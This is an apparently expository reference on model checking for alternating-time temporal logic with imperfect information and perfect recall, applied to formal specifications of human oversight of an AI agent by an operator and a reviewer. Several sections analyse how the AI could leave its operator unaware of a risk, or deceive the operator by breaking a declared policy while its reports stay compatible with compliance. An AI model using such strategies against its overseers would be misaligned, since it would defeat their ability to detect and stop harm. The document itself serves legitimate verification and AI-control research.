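# Why ability logics with memory and partial observation cannot be checked in general, and what that means for specifying informed human control of AI

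## How human control is written as a claim about ability

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes human oversight of AI to mean the supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operations or effects. Logicians can make part of this definition exact by treating the people and the AI as players in a game and asking whether the people have a plan that keeps the system safe whatever the AI does. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a widely used language for such questions. Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a formula of the logic holds in a given model. For ATL, this takes little computation relative to the size of the model if every player sees everything, but no algorithm can do it in general if the players each see only part of what happens and remember what they see.

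### Games, strategies and the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩

*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents a logic designed for open systems, whose behaviour depends on their environment as well as their own state. Older temporal logics can express that a property holds on every possible run of a system, or on at least one. Neither fits a system that makes some of the choices while its environment makes the rest, because what matters then is whether the system can ensure the property whatever the environment chooses.

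Their model is the concurrent game structure. It has a finite set of players, a finite set of states, and a set of propositions such as "harm", each true in some states and false in others. Every player has at least one available move in every state. In each round, all players choose a move at once, and the current state and their moves together determine the next state. A run is an infinite sequence of states that can arise this way.

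The grammar of ATL is short:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ)

Here p and q are propositions and A is a group of players. X means "in the next state", G means "always from now on", U means "until", and F means "now or at some later time" (Fp is short for "true U p"). In ATL, every temporal operator needs its own ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ directly in front of it. The larger logic ATL* drops that rule, so it allows ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(Fp ∧ Fq), which means that the group has one strategy guaranteeing that p and q each hold at some point.

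A strategy is a complete conditional plan. A perfect-recall strategy assigns a move to every finite history of states, while a memoryless strategy assigns one to each state. When each member of a group A follows a fixed strategy and everyone else moves freely, the runs that can occur are the outcomes of the group's joint strategy. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true in a state when A has a joint strategy whose outcomes from that state all satisfy γ.

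The other players face no restriction. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) describes this as the standard convention for memoryless ATL, where only the coalition inside the brackets has to play without memory. This is the cautious choice for oversight, because a claim that two overseers can keep a system safe is then true only if they can do so even against an AI that remembers everything or makes lucky guesses.

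Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, illustrates the operator with two robots pushing a carriage around a ring of three positions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The carriage moves clockwise if only robot 1 pushes, anticlockwise if only robot 2 pushes, and stays still if both push or both wait. Neither robot alone can bring the carriage to a chosen position. But if the carriage starts at position 0, robot 1 can keep it off position 1 forever by waiting when it is at 0 and pushing when it is at 2.

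### What the players can see and remember

The model so far assumes that every player knows the exact state. To drop that assumption, logicians add an equivalence relation ∼a on the states for each player a, where q ∼a q′ means that a cannot tell q and q′ apart. Player a must have the same moves in both states, since otherwise a could tell them apart by the moves available. The relation also defines a knowledge operator K_a, where K_a φ is true in q when φ is true in every state that a cannot tell from q. Those states include q itself, so whatever a player knows is true.

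Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, give the two robots limited senses. Robot 1 perceives only the colour of the floor and cannot tell position 0 from position 2. Robot 2 perceives only its texture and cannot tell position 0 from position 1. In position 0, neither robot knows where the carriage is, though they would know if they pooled what they perceive. Their information is incomparable, meaning that each can observe something the other cannot.

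Robot 1's plan for avoiding position 1 now fails because it requires waiting in one position and pushing in another that looks the same to the robot. A player can carry out a plan only if it prescribes the same move wherever the player's observations are the same. Such a plan is called a uniform strategy. A memoryless strategy s is uniform for player a if q ∼a q′ implies s(q) = s(q′). With perfect recall, s must prescribe the same move after any two histories of equal length that player a cannot tell apart at any step. The lengths must be equal because a player with perfect recall can always count the rounds. A group's strategy is uniform when each member's part is uniform for that member. Members cannot use each other's observations unless the model contains moves for communicating them.

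There are four versions of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, depending on whether the agents in A can see everything and whether they can remember everything. Bulling and Jamroga, in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, label each version with two letters. The first is I for perfect information or i for imperfect, and the second is R for perfect recall or r for imperfect.

| Version | A strategy assigns moves to | Must it be uniform? |
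|---|---|---|
| IR | histories | no |
| Ir | states | no |
| iR | histories | yes |
| ir | states | yes |

Imperfect information also requires a choice between two readings of ability. A group has what Jamroga calls objective ability if it has a uniform strategy that works from the actual state. Subjective ability, the more common reading, also requires the strategy to work from every state that some member of the group cannot tell from the actual one. The members can then identify the strategy as a good one, within the limits of what they can see. The two readings agree when every member recognises the starting state.

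### An AI agent, an operator and a reviewer

The following example is original to this reference. An AI agent A works in rounds. An operator O sees only the agent's reports, and a reviewer R sees only the system log. To stop the work, O and R must both press a button in the same round.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* makes a similar distinction for oversight in practice. In synchronous oversight, people watch operations live and can step in at once, while in asynchronous oversight they periodically review logs or audits. O is a synchronous overseer. R reads logs, as an asynchronous overseer would, but here reads each entry in time to act on it.

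To make the example checkable, let each report show whether A is working on public or private data, and let each log entry show whether A's latest call went to an internal or external destination. This gives four working states. The proposition risk is true only in the dangerous one, where A is working on private data and its latest call was external. The model also has a start state, a halted state and a state of harm. Both overseers recognise these three states, and A sees everything. In the opening round, O and R can only wait because there is nothing to stop yet, and A picks the first working state. In every later round, O and R each press or wait. If both press, the work halts for good. Otherwise, the risk state leads to harm, and any other working state leads to whichever working state A picks next.

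Three formulas express three things one might want from such an arrangement:

- C1 = ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G ¬harm. The overseers have a joint strategy that prevents harm for ever.
- C2 = ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F(risk ∧ ¬K_O risk). The AI cannot force a situation in which there is a risk and the operator does not know it.
- C3 = ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F(risk ∧ B_O ¬risk). The AI cannot force a situation in which there is a risk and the operator believes there is none.

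Here A is a group whose only member is the AI agent. B_O is a belief operator, and B_O p holds when p is true in every situation that O considers plausible. Such a belief can be false, because people can misjudge what is plausible. C1 has the same form as the formula Alur and colleagues use to express controllability in engineering, where a controller must keep a machine inside a set of safe states.

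C1 is true in the example. O can press whenever the report reads "private", and R can press whenever the log reads "external". The risk state is then the only working state in which both press, so the work halts only there. Each overseer's rule depends only on the current observation, so the strategy is memoryless as well as uniform.

C2 is false. A opens with private data and an external call, and O reads "private", which is true but would fit an internal call just as well. Whether C3 is true depends on what O expects. If O assumes that private data stays inside, O believes that there is no risk, and C3 is false too. If O keeps both possibilities in mind, O has no belief either way, and C3 is true. C2 implies C3 as long as the situations that O finds plausible are some of those that fit O's observations, because O then cannot know that there is a risk and also believe that there is none.

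### Why C1 alone is too weak

One reason is almost embarrassing. O and R could ignore their screens and press at every opportunity. The work would halt after the opening round, no harm would follow, and C1 would be true. It would remain true if both screens were blank, or if A composed everything on them. ATL* can exclude this trick with a demand for useful work:

⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G(¬harm ∧ (risk ∨ halted ∨ X ¬halted))

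This formula also requires that the work halt only directly from a risk state. Blank screens are no longer enough to satisfy it, but pressing both when the screen shows "private" and when it shows "external" still is.

Like C1, the repaired formula still has a deeper limitation. It states what the overseers could bring about but sets no condition on what they know while they do it. Under the strategy that makes it true, O presses the button at every "private" report without knowing whether there is a risk, and can tell only afterwards, from whether the work halts or continues. A's choice of data determines in which rounds O presses, so A can make O press a hundred times in a row with no effect. An actual operator may then stop pressing, but C1 would still be true, because it requires only that a good strategy exist and that the overseers could follow it.

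The philosophical paper *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) separates these ingredients. It holds that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. C1 is a claim about causal power. Uniformity adds only the epistemic access needed to execute the plan, while C2 and C3 address epistemic access directly. None of the three formulas covers self-control or intentions, yet an overseer who is unwilling to make the effort is ineffective even with the best strategy. An overseer can also have knowledge without power. If O were also given the log but the stop buttons were disconnected, C2 would become true and C1 false. Carey and Everitt's causal definition of human control also aims to capture more than ability, and it matters later for learned agents.

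C2 could be considered too strong, because the two overseers in the example prevent every harm even though O lacks the knowledge it requires. But they can do this only because they agreed on a good rule beforehand and stick to it. If they are to judge cases as they arise, someone has to know what the case is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also allows that different contexts require different levels of epistemic access. A designer might settle for distributed knowledge, which is what a group would know after pooling its observations, and which O and R have in the risk state.

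C2 can also be too weak. Because it only denies that A has an ability, it is true if, for every strategy of A, the others have some way to avoid the bad outcome, even if they cannot find out what it is. Alur and colleagues use the term "collaborative invariance" when a component cannot violate a property on its own and the remaining components may cooperate to maintain it. If O and R could already press in the first round, C2 would be true, since A could not rule out that both press before any work begins, but the operator's reports would be as uninformative as before. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(risk → K_O risk), with an empty coalition, closes this loophole by requiring that O know of every risk on every possible run. It is false whether or not O and R can press in the first round.

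### Which ability claims imply which

Take a single claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ with no further ability claim inside γ. Its four versions are not independent:

true under ir ⇒ true under iR ⇒ true under IR

The first step converts the memoryless uniform strategy into a perfect-recall strategy that looks only at the last state of each history. If two histories look the same to a player, their last states do too, so the new strategy is also uniform, and it produces the same runs. The second step holds because a uniform strategy is already a strategy in the unrestricted sense. For a denial such as ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ, the implications reverse, so if A cannot force γ with perfect information and perfect recall, it cannot force γ with less information or memory.

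The best way to establish C1 is to find a memoryless uniform strategy for O and R, as in the example, because C1 then holds in the stronger versions too. C2 and C3 are safest when they hold against an AI that sees and remembers everything. The chain compares only strategies, so K_O and B_O must keep the same meaning throughout. This matters because an operator who remembers past reports may know more than one who sees only the latest.

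Neither arrow reverses, and Jamroga gives an example for each. In one, a robber stands before a vault whose one-digit code, 0 or 1, a guard has reset that morning. With perfect information, the robber has a winning strategy, which is to enter whichever digit is the code. But he cannot tell the two situations apart, so no uniform strategy guarantees that the vault opens. Plain ATL does not require uniformity, so its formula for "the robber can open the vault" is still true. Adding a knowledge operator does not fix this, because the formula for "the robber knows that he can" is also true.

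The other story concerns memory. A man in a shooting gallery knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells, and he can shoot left, shoot right or look. Looking shows him where the duck is, but he then returns to a state that looks the same as before. If he remembers what he saw, he can look once and then shoot the correct cell. Without memory, he must make the same move whenever the scene looks the same, so he either shoots blindly or keeps looking forever.

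The duck example also shows why the chain excludes nested claims. For the man without memory, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is false, but ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩F shot is true. He looks, and when he sees the duck, the inner ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ lets him choose a new strategy, either "shoot left whatever happens" or "shoot right whatever happens". The second choice that nesting allows partly makes up for his lack of memory.

With perfect information, by contrast, the same ATL formulas are true whether players have memory (IR) or not (Ir). Memory makes a difference only in ATL*, where a goal like Fp ∧ Fq may require a player to return to a state and act differently the second time.

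### What "decidable" means, and how costs are measured

A problem is decidable when some algorithm gives the correct yes or no for every input and always finishes. It is undecidable when no algorithm can do this, however much time and memory it has; particular inputs may still be easy. Among decidable problems, complexity classes sort the harder from the easier by how the cost grows with the size of the input. Jamroga gives informal descriptions of the ones that matter here:

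- P contains the problems that an ordinary (deterministic) machine solves in a number of steps polynomial in the input size.
- NP contains those that a machine solves in polynomially many steps if it is allowed to guess, and guesses well.
- Δ₂ᴾ contains those that an ordinary machine solves in polynomial time when it may put questions to an oracle for an NP problem along the way.
- PSPACE contains those that need only polynomially many memory cells, however long the computation takes.
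- EXPTIME contains those that an ordinary machine solves in exponential time.
- k-EXPTIME allows a stack of k exponents in the time bound, so that 2EXPTIME means doubly exponential time.
- Nonelementary problems may need a stack of exponents with no fixed height.

A problem is complete for a complexity class when it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. These classes measure worst-case difficulty and ignore constant factors. The measure also depends on what counts as the input. Engineers usually describe a system with variables rather than listing its states, and r yes-or-no variables can yield up to 2^r states. A method that is linear in the number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the description.

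The baseline for what follows is perfect information, where Alur and colleagues check an ATL formula in time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. Model checking for ATL* is 2EXPTIME-complete. The ATL procedure for C1 starts with all states in which harm is false. It removes every state from which O and R cannot force the next state to lie in the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the example, it removes nothing because O and R can both press in the risk state, so it ends after one pass.

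The procedure relies on an equivalence: a group can keep φ true for ever exactly when φ is true now and the group can force a next state from which it can keep φ true for ever. Jamroga shows that this equivalence fails under imperfect information. The right move in one state may be wrong in another that looks the same, so the algorithm can no longer evaluate each state separately. If the players also have perfect recall, the same problem arises for histories, and there are infinitely many of them. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, noted that model checking is undecidable for most models with this combination.

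## Two overseers who see different things: the undecidability proof

C1 is the claim that O and R together can prevent harm forever. It falls under the combination that Schobbens mentions, in which each overseer sees only part of what happens but may remember everything it sees. Logicians treated the undecidability of such claims as settled years before anyone published a proof. The proof needed only three agents, two of whom see a single bit each, and one safety goal.

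### An announced theorem and its forerunners

Alur and colleagues stated the theorem near the end of their paper on ATL, with a two-sentence proof. The proof cites a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis, who had shown that no algorithm decides the outcome of multi-player games with incomplete information. It then notes that this is the same problem as checking a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fp. Yannakakis's argument stayed unpublished. Dima, Enea and Guelev still wrote in *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* that the problem "is believed to be undecidable" and that they knew of no self-contained proof. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied one in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

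In the meantime, there was good reason to believe the theorem, because closely related results had long been known. *Multiple-person alternation* (Peterson and Reif, 1979) extended the standard machine models of complexity theory to teams that play with incomplete information. Its results include a three-player game with a constant space bound for which no algorithm can decide whether the team wins. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) gave a much broader result. A game is hierarchical if the team members can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. The paper reports that for every game that is not hierarchical, there is another with the same players and the same rights to see information in which two questions are undecidable: whether the team can force a win in finitely many moves, and whether it can go on forever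 without losing. Checking C1 means answering a question of the second kind.

The same obstacle appears in distributed synthesis, where the task is to find a program for each of several processors so that their joint behaviour satisfies a specification whatever inputs arrive. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether such programs exist. This is true even for two processors, if each receives its own input and they cannot communicate. Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, later showed that the problem is undecidable exactly when the architecture contains an information fork, meaning that two processes receive information from the environment and neither can fully deduce what the other received. A single algorithm handles every specification for all architectures without a fork.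 Checking an architecture for forks takes time proportional to n²·v for n processes and v variables.

These results are closely connected. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* (2020) treats Peterson and Reif's theorem as the game version of Pnueli and Rosner's. The team problem is undecidable even for two players with a reachability goal, and *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) uses it to show that no algorithm can decide whether certain games have a Nash equilibrium. Alur and colleagues invoked the two older theorems only for a variant of ATL in which a scheduler decides who moves when. They remark that undecidability is easier to prove there than in games where everyone moves in step with a common clock.

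### A tape spread across many runs

Dima and Ţiplea argue by reduction. They show how to turn any Turing machine M into a finite game with agents 1, 2 and 3, and prove that ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok is true at the start of the game exactly when M never halts. An algorithm that could check this formula in every finite model could therefore also decide which Turing machines halt, which no algorithm can do.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite list of control states and a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Here the tape has a left end but no right end, and every cell starts blank. Each rule has the form "if the control state is q and the head reads b, then write d, move one cell left or right, and go to control state q′". At most one rule applies at any moment. A machine M halts when no rule applies or when a rule would move the head off the left end.

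A finite game has a fixed number of states, whereas M may fill more and more tape, so the proof spreads the tape across the different runs that the game could be on. After seven rounds, for example, there are eight possible histories, and each settled history holds at most one cell. Together they contain the whole tape, though no single run contains more than one cell of it.

Agent 3 determines which cell that is in the opening phase, by choosing in each round whether to continue or to settle (the paper calls these moves br₂ and br₁). If it settles at once, the run represents the left border of the tape. If it continues once and then settles, the run represents cell 1. Continuing twice gives a separator to the right of cell 1, three times gives cell 2, and so on. After settling, agent 3 has no more choices.

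Agents 1 and 2 each observe one bit. As long as agent 3 continues, the game alternates between two states. Agent 1's bit is on in one of them, agent 2's bit is on in the other, and both bits are off everywhere else. The agents thus see the following:

| Agent 3 continues | The run becomes | Agent 1's bit is on after round | Agent 2's bit is on after round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 times | left border | never | never |
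| 1 time | cell 1 | 1 | never |
| 2 times | separator 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 times | cell 2 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 4 times | separator 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 5 times | cell 3 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 |

Any two neighbouring rows look the same to one of the agents and different to the other. Writing ∼₁ and ∼₂ for "agent 1 (or agent 2) cannot tell them apart", the whole tape forms a chain:

border ∼₂ cell 1 ∼₁ separator 1 ∼₂ cell 2 ∼₁ separator 2 ∼₂ cell 3 ∼₁ …

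Since strategies must be uniform, agent 1 must do the same thing in cell 2 and on separator 2, and agent 2 must do the same thing on separator 2 and in cell 3. The agents send each other no messages. Information moves along the tape only because each agent must treat two neighbouring runs the same way.

The rest of the construction makes the agents use this link to simulate M. They can make any of their moves in any state, but nearly all moves lead to an error state, the only state where ok is false. To win, the team needs a single strategy that avoids the error state on every run.

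### One step of the machine in full

The first task is to put the head on the tape. After two rounds, the border run reaches a state where agent 2 must make a special move, (q₀), to avoid the error state. Agent 2 cannot tell the border from cell 1, so it makes the same move in cell 1, and there the move places the head in the initial control state q₀. After three rounds, the runs together represent M's starting position, with the head on a single blank cell. The tape is complete after rounds 3, 5, 7 and so on.

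Suppose that after seven rounds the three cells hold a, b and c, with the head on b and M in control state q. M has a rule that when it reads b in state q, it writes d, moves right and goes to state q′. The tape should then change to a d c, with the head on c. This change takes two rounds.

In round 8, the run for cell 2 is in a state that records both b and q. It avoids the error state only if agent 1 makes the move (q, q′, R) and agent 2 stays idle. Here q is the old control state, q′ is the new one and R is the direction. After this move, the cell holds d and no head. Agent 1 cannot tell cell 2 from separator 2, so it makes the same move on the separator, where the move leads to a state that stores the signal (q, q′, R).

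In round 9, separator 2 escapes the error state only if agent 2 repeats the signal, which returns the separator to its neutral state. Agent 2 cannot tell separator 2 from cell 3, so it makes the same move in cell 3. That move places the head on c in control state q′, as the rule requires.

| | Border | Cell 1 | Sep. 1 | Cell 2 | Sep. 2 | Cell 3 | Sep. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 7 | border | a | neutral | b, head in q | neutral | c | neutral |
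| Agent 1 in round 8 | idle | idle | idle | (q, q′, R) | (q, q′, R) | idle | idle |
| After round 8 | border | a | neutral | d | (q, q′, R) | c | neutral |
| Agent 2 in round 9 | idle | idle | idle | idle | (q, q′, R) | (q, q′, R) | idle |
| After round 9 | border | a | neutral | d | neutral | c, head in q′ | neutral |

Agent 2 is idle everywhere in round 8, and agent 1 is idle everywhere in round 9. In these two rounds, the run on which agent 3 has not yet settled branches off a blank cell 4 and a separator 4. The tape grows by one cell with each step of the machine, so the head can never move past the end of the tape.

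A left move works the same way with the roles exchanged. Agent 2 signals in the cell that has the head and on the separator to its left, and agent 1 then passes the signal from that separator to the next cell on the left. (The paper's list of transitions assigns the opening signal of a left move to agent 1. This must be a misprint, because the paper's own strategies assign it to agent 2, and coming from agent 1 it would cause an error on the separator to the right.)

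The agents also cannot create a second head. In a cell without the head, only agent 2 may signal right and only agent 1 may signal left. On a neutral separator, only agent 1 may signal right and only agent 2 may signal left. If agent 2 signaled right in cell 3 for no reason, it would have to do the same on separator 2, where that is an error. Similar checks cover the other cases. So as long as M has a next step, the only combination of moves that keeps all the runs safe is the one that carries out that step.

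Suppose that M halts. If it halts because no rule applies, no safe move is left at the cell with the head. If it halts because the head would move off the left end of the tape, agent 2 must signal in cell 1 and be idle on the border, although it cannot tell the two apart. Either way, every strategy the team can choose has at least one run that ends in the error state. Agent 3 can reach that run by settling at the right moment, so the formula is false.

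If M never halts, the team wins by computing its moves. Each agent counts the times its own bit has been on, which narrows the run down to two neighbours on the chain, and counts the rounds to track how far M has got. It then simulates M up to that point, checks whether the head is about to send a signal through this part of the tape, and moves accordingly. Both agents simulate the same machine, so their moves always fit together. Dima and Ţiplea note that these strategies are primitive recursive, which roughly means that a program can compute them using only loops whose length is fixed before they begin. The agents can therefore compute every move, but whether safe moves will eventually run out is undecidable.

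### The same game with O and R

To turn the game into a case of C1, let O be agent 1, R agent 2 and A agent 3, and let harm be true only in the error state. The formula ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩G ok then becomes ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩G ¬harm. O's report consists of one indicator light and R's log of another, and the AI only decides when to stop. Nobody would design oversight this way, but a general checker for C1 would have to handle every finite model with these three participants, including those that encode Turing machines.

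The original example, in which O reads about data and R reads about destinations, belongs to the same class, and checking it took a few lines. We can't tell from the theorem how many of the models that come up in practice are as easy to check.

Incomparable information is the most important feature of the game. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the two indistinguishability relations make the simulation possible. If R could also see O's light, R would know exactly which run the game was on. R's links in the chain would then vanish, and a signal could get from a cell to its separator but no further. *Synthesis in Presence of Dynamic Links* proves that the corresponding game with two allies is decidable when one of them has perfect information. The wider class of hierarchical games is also decidable, according to *Lower bounds for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (2001),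 and *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) still relies on this exception.

The simulation also needs perfect recall. Once agent 3 has settled, both lights stay off for good, so the current observation carries no information about the cell, the round or the machine. A memoryless R has only one move for "on" and one for "off", which is too few even for the border run, where R must play (q₀) in one round and idle in the next although its light is off both times. The memoryless version of the formula is therefore false for every M, while the version with perfect recall is true for every M that never halts. The problem remains undecidable with finite memory if the memory's size has no fixed limit, as a later section explains.

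The proof uses a formula with only one ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ followed by one temporal operator, so undecidability does not depend on nesting or on the richer formulas of ATL*. The formula contains no knowledge operator, and imperfect information enters only through the requirement that strategies be uniform. Dima and Ţiplea say that their construction works for both objective and subjective ability, and a small adjustment shows why. If both overseers can recognise the start state, the two readings agree, and the rest of the argument is unchanged because every history begins in that state.

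The undecidability also does not depend on how intelligent the AI is or how much it sees. Reif and Peterson show that replacing the opposing team with one opponent who sees everything does not affect whether a team has a winning strategy. A designer may have good reasons to hide information from A, but doing so does not make C1 easier to check. Chatterjee and Doyen (2014), in *Games with a Weak Adversary*, likewise state the undecidability for any game of two allies against a third player with parity objectives, a broad family of goals that includes safety and reachability.

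### Half of the question yields to search

An undecidable question may still have answers that a patient search can confirm. For C1, the search can confirm a "no".

For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the procedure lists every joint uniform strategy for the first n rounds and tests whether any of them avoids harm throughout those rounds, whatever A does. The list is finite because there are finitely many histories of length n and finitely many moves. If every strategy fails at some n, then no strategy can avoid harm forever, so the procedure can stop and report that C1 is false.

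The search also finds every false instance. Suppose that for every n some strategy survives n rounds. The surviving strategies form an infinite tree, with each (n+1)-round strategy below the n-round strategy it extends. Each strategy has only finitely many one-round extensions, so by König's lemma the tree has an infinite branch. The strategies along that branch combine into one strategy that avoids harm in every round. This strategy is uniform, because uniformity only involves comparing histories of equal length and every strategy on the branch is uniform. C1 is then true. So if C1 is false, there is some n at which every strategy fails, and the search will reach it.

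If C1 is true, the search never ends. No procedure can confirm every true instance, because running it alongside this search would decide C1 in every model, which is impossible.

For a reachability goal ⟨⟨O,R⟩⟩F p, a search can confirm every "yes" answer. If O and R have a strategy that always leads to p eventually, then p occurs on every run within some fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, the histories that have not yet reached p would form an infinite tree with finite branching, and by König's lemma some run would avoid p forever, which contradicts the assumption. A search through longer and longer strategies therefore finds a winning one if it exists. Alur and colleagues' theorem proves that the problem is undecidable for goals of this form, so no procedure can also confirm every case in which O and R have no such strategy.

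A search of this kind can refute a false safety claim with a finite certificate, but it may never establish that a claim is true, which is what a developer would want to show a regulator. Nor is there a general way to compute a deadline after which the team's survival counts as proof. If M halts after k steps, the team in Dima and Ţiplea's game can hold out for exactly 2k + 3 rounds. A computable deadline that worked for every game would therefore give a computable deadline for the halting of every Turing machine, and no such deadline exists.

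The search is also very large even when there are only a few rounds. In the small example, O reads "public" or "private" in each round of work and either presses or waits. Three rounds allow 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 different sequences of reports, so O has 2¹⁴ = 16,384 strategies, and O and R together have about 268 million. With a fourth round, the pair has 2⁶⁰, more than a billion billion. C1 is decidable if the deployment is certain to end after a fixed number of rounds, and Reif and Peterson give algorithms for games with such limits, but enumerating every strategy is clearly not a practical way to check it.

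### A single overseer

Model checking becomes decidable when only one person oversees the AI. Alur and colleagues prove that, for games in which players take turns, model checking under imperfect information is EXPTIME-complete if every ⟨⟨ ⟩⟩ in the formula contains just one player. The problem is that hard even for one fixed formula. Their lower bound comes from Reif's *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984), which gives doubly exponential time for his hardest games. The two figures are compatible because Reif describes game positions compactly instead of listing them, which accounts for the additional exponential.

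Reif's method, which Reif and Peterson later extended to hierarchical teams, is a powerset construction. It replaces each state of the game with the set of all states the game could be in, given what the overseer has seen and done. The overseer always knows this set, so the new game has perfect information and the ordinary algorithm applies. For a safety goal, the overseer wins by keeping the set free of harmful states. A game with n states has up to 2ⁿ such sets, which is why the method can take exponential time.

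In a version of the small example where O's button alone stops the work, the game has seven states and therefore 127 non-empty sets of states. Only five of these sets can occur: the start state alone, the two states that fit "public", the two that fit "private", the halted state alone and the state of harm alone. At "private", one of the two possible states is the risk state, so waiting could lead to harm, but pressing leads to the halted state. At "public", waiting is safe. The algorithm quickly finds O's strategy, which is to press at "private" and wait at "public".

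The restriction to one overseer still allows some kinds of team. Reif and Peterson show that team members with exactly the same rights to see things can be treated as one player, so ten people in front of the same screen count as a single overseer. A team that acts on its pooled observations also counts as one, and Dima and colleagues obtain a decidable logic for such teams.

With O and R at separate screens, the construction fails because neither can keep such a set up to date alone. Suppose that O, as agent 1, has worked out that the run is either cell 3 or separator 3. What happens next in cell 3 depends on whether R signals there. R cannot tell cell 3 from separator 2, so R's move depends on what separator 2 requires. O therefore has to work out the contents of separator 2, even though O knows the run is not separator 2. Those contents depend on O's move in cell 2, and R cannot tell cell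 2 from separator 1, so the chain of dependencies continues back to the border. The chain grows longer each round, so no finite number of sets is enough for every game.

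## What knowledge and belief conditions add to the difficulty

C1 is hard to check because two overseers with different screens have to act together. C2 and C3 avoid this problem because they concern only what the AI agent A can force. They are hard to check because they use the operators K_O and B_O, and what O knows or believes depends on everything O has seen so far. Both conditions are decidable, but the computation needed to check them grows exponentially. Some stronger conditions are again undecidable, such as a requirement that O and R together keep O informed.

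### Why a ban on deception needs more than knowledge

The formula ¬⟨⟨A⟩⟩F(risk ∧ K_O ¬risk) means that the AI, A, cannot bring about a state in which there is a risk but its operator, O, knows there is none. Requiring this would not forbid deception, because the formula is true in every model, including those in which A deceives O. K_O ¬risk holds only where risk is false, so the condition in brackets is contradictory and no strategy can bring it about.

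C2 avoids the problem by using ignorance. It covers every case in which O fails to know of a risk, whether because A misled O, because the report came late or because the screen never showed the relevant fact. C3 uses belief instead, and is closer to what people mean by deception, since it concerns an operator who has got something wrong. As the first section showed, whether C3 is true depends on what O finds plausible, so a designer has to specify that first. (Causal models define belief and deception differently, as the section on learned agents explains.)

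### Belief based on a declared policy

The following definition is original to this reference. Suppose that A's developer has published a policy D, which lists the moves that A may make in each state. A history fits D if every move A makes in it is on the list. If the states do not reveal A's moves, the modeller can record the latest move in the state. After a history h, O considers plausible

- all histories of the same length that give O the same observations and fit D, if there are any;
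- otherwise, all histories of the same length that give O the same observations.

B_O p is true after h when p is true at the end of every plausible history.

There is always at least one plausible history, so O never believes both p and ¬p. Every plausible history also fits what O has observed, so O believes whatever it knows, and C2 implies C3. O can have a false belief only if A has broken its policy D and O's observations are still compatible with compliance. If A has kept to D, the actual history is one of the plausible ones, so everything O believes is true. If no history consistent with O's observations fits D, belief reduces to knowledge, which is always true.

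In the small example, an operator who assumes that private data stays inside is relying on a policy D that allows only internal calls with private data. A can break D without O noticing, so C3 is false even though O's screen shows nothing untrue.

The second line of the definition sets how O responds to a surprise, and that response alone can change whether C3 is true. Suppose D has two clauses: A never works on private data, and A never combines private data with an external call. When O reads "private", A has visibly broken the first clause, so no history fits. O falls back on what O knows, which does not settle whether there is a risk, so C3 is true. A more trusting operator with the same screen and the same AI might instead assume that A has broken as few clauses as possible. An internal call breaks one clause and an external call breaks two, so this operator believes that there is no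 risk, and C3 is false.

C3 is also easy to satisfy trivially. If D permits everything, belief is the same as knowledge, and C3 becomes the empty formula from the start of this section. An operator who trusts nothing cannot be deceived in this sense but may still know nothing, so C3 is a poor condition without C2.

### Checking C2 with pairs

To check C2, an algorithm has to track what O knows after each history, and the latest observation alone is not enough to determine this. Shilov and Garanina illustrate this with a coin puzzle in *Combining Knowledge and Fixpoints* (2002). One of five coins is false and is either lighter or heavier than the others, and a sixth coin is known to be good. The solver first weighs coins 1 and 2 against coins 5 and 6. If the left pan is lighter, then coin 1 or 2 is light or coin 5 is heavy. The solver next weighs coin 1 against coin 2. If they balance, coin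 5 is false, but only a solver who remembers the first weighing can conclude this.

The standard method, which Cohen and Lomuscio describe in *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, pairs each state s with a knowledge set X of all the states the agent considers possible. When the original model moves from s to s′, the paired model moves from (s, X) to (s′, X′). X′ contains every state that can follow some state in X and looks like s′ to the agent. K_O risk is true at (s, X) exactly when risk is true in every state in X.

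The rest of the check is this reference's own derivation. Call a pair blind if risk is true in s but false in at least one state in X. C2 then says that A cannot force the game into a blind pair. Now let A see everything, including the knowledge set. This turns the problem into an ordinary perfect-information game:

1. Mark every blind pair.
2. Mark every other pair in which A has a move that leads to a marked pair whatever O and R do.
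3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

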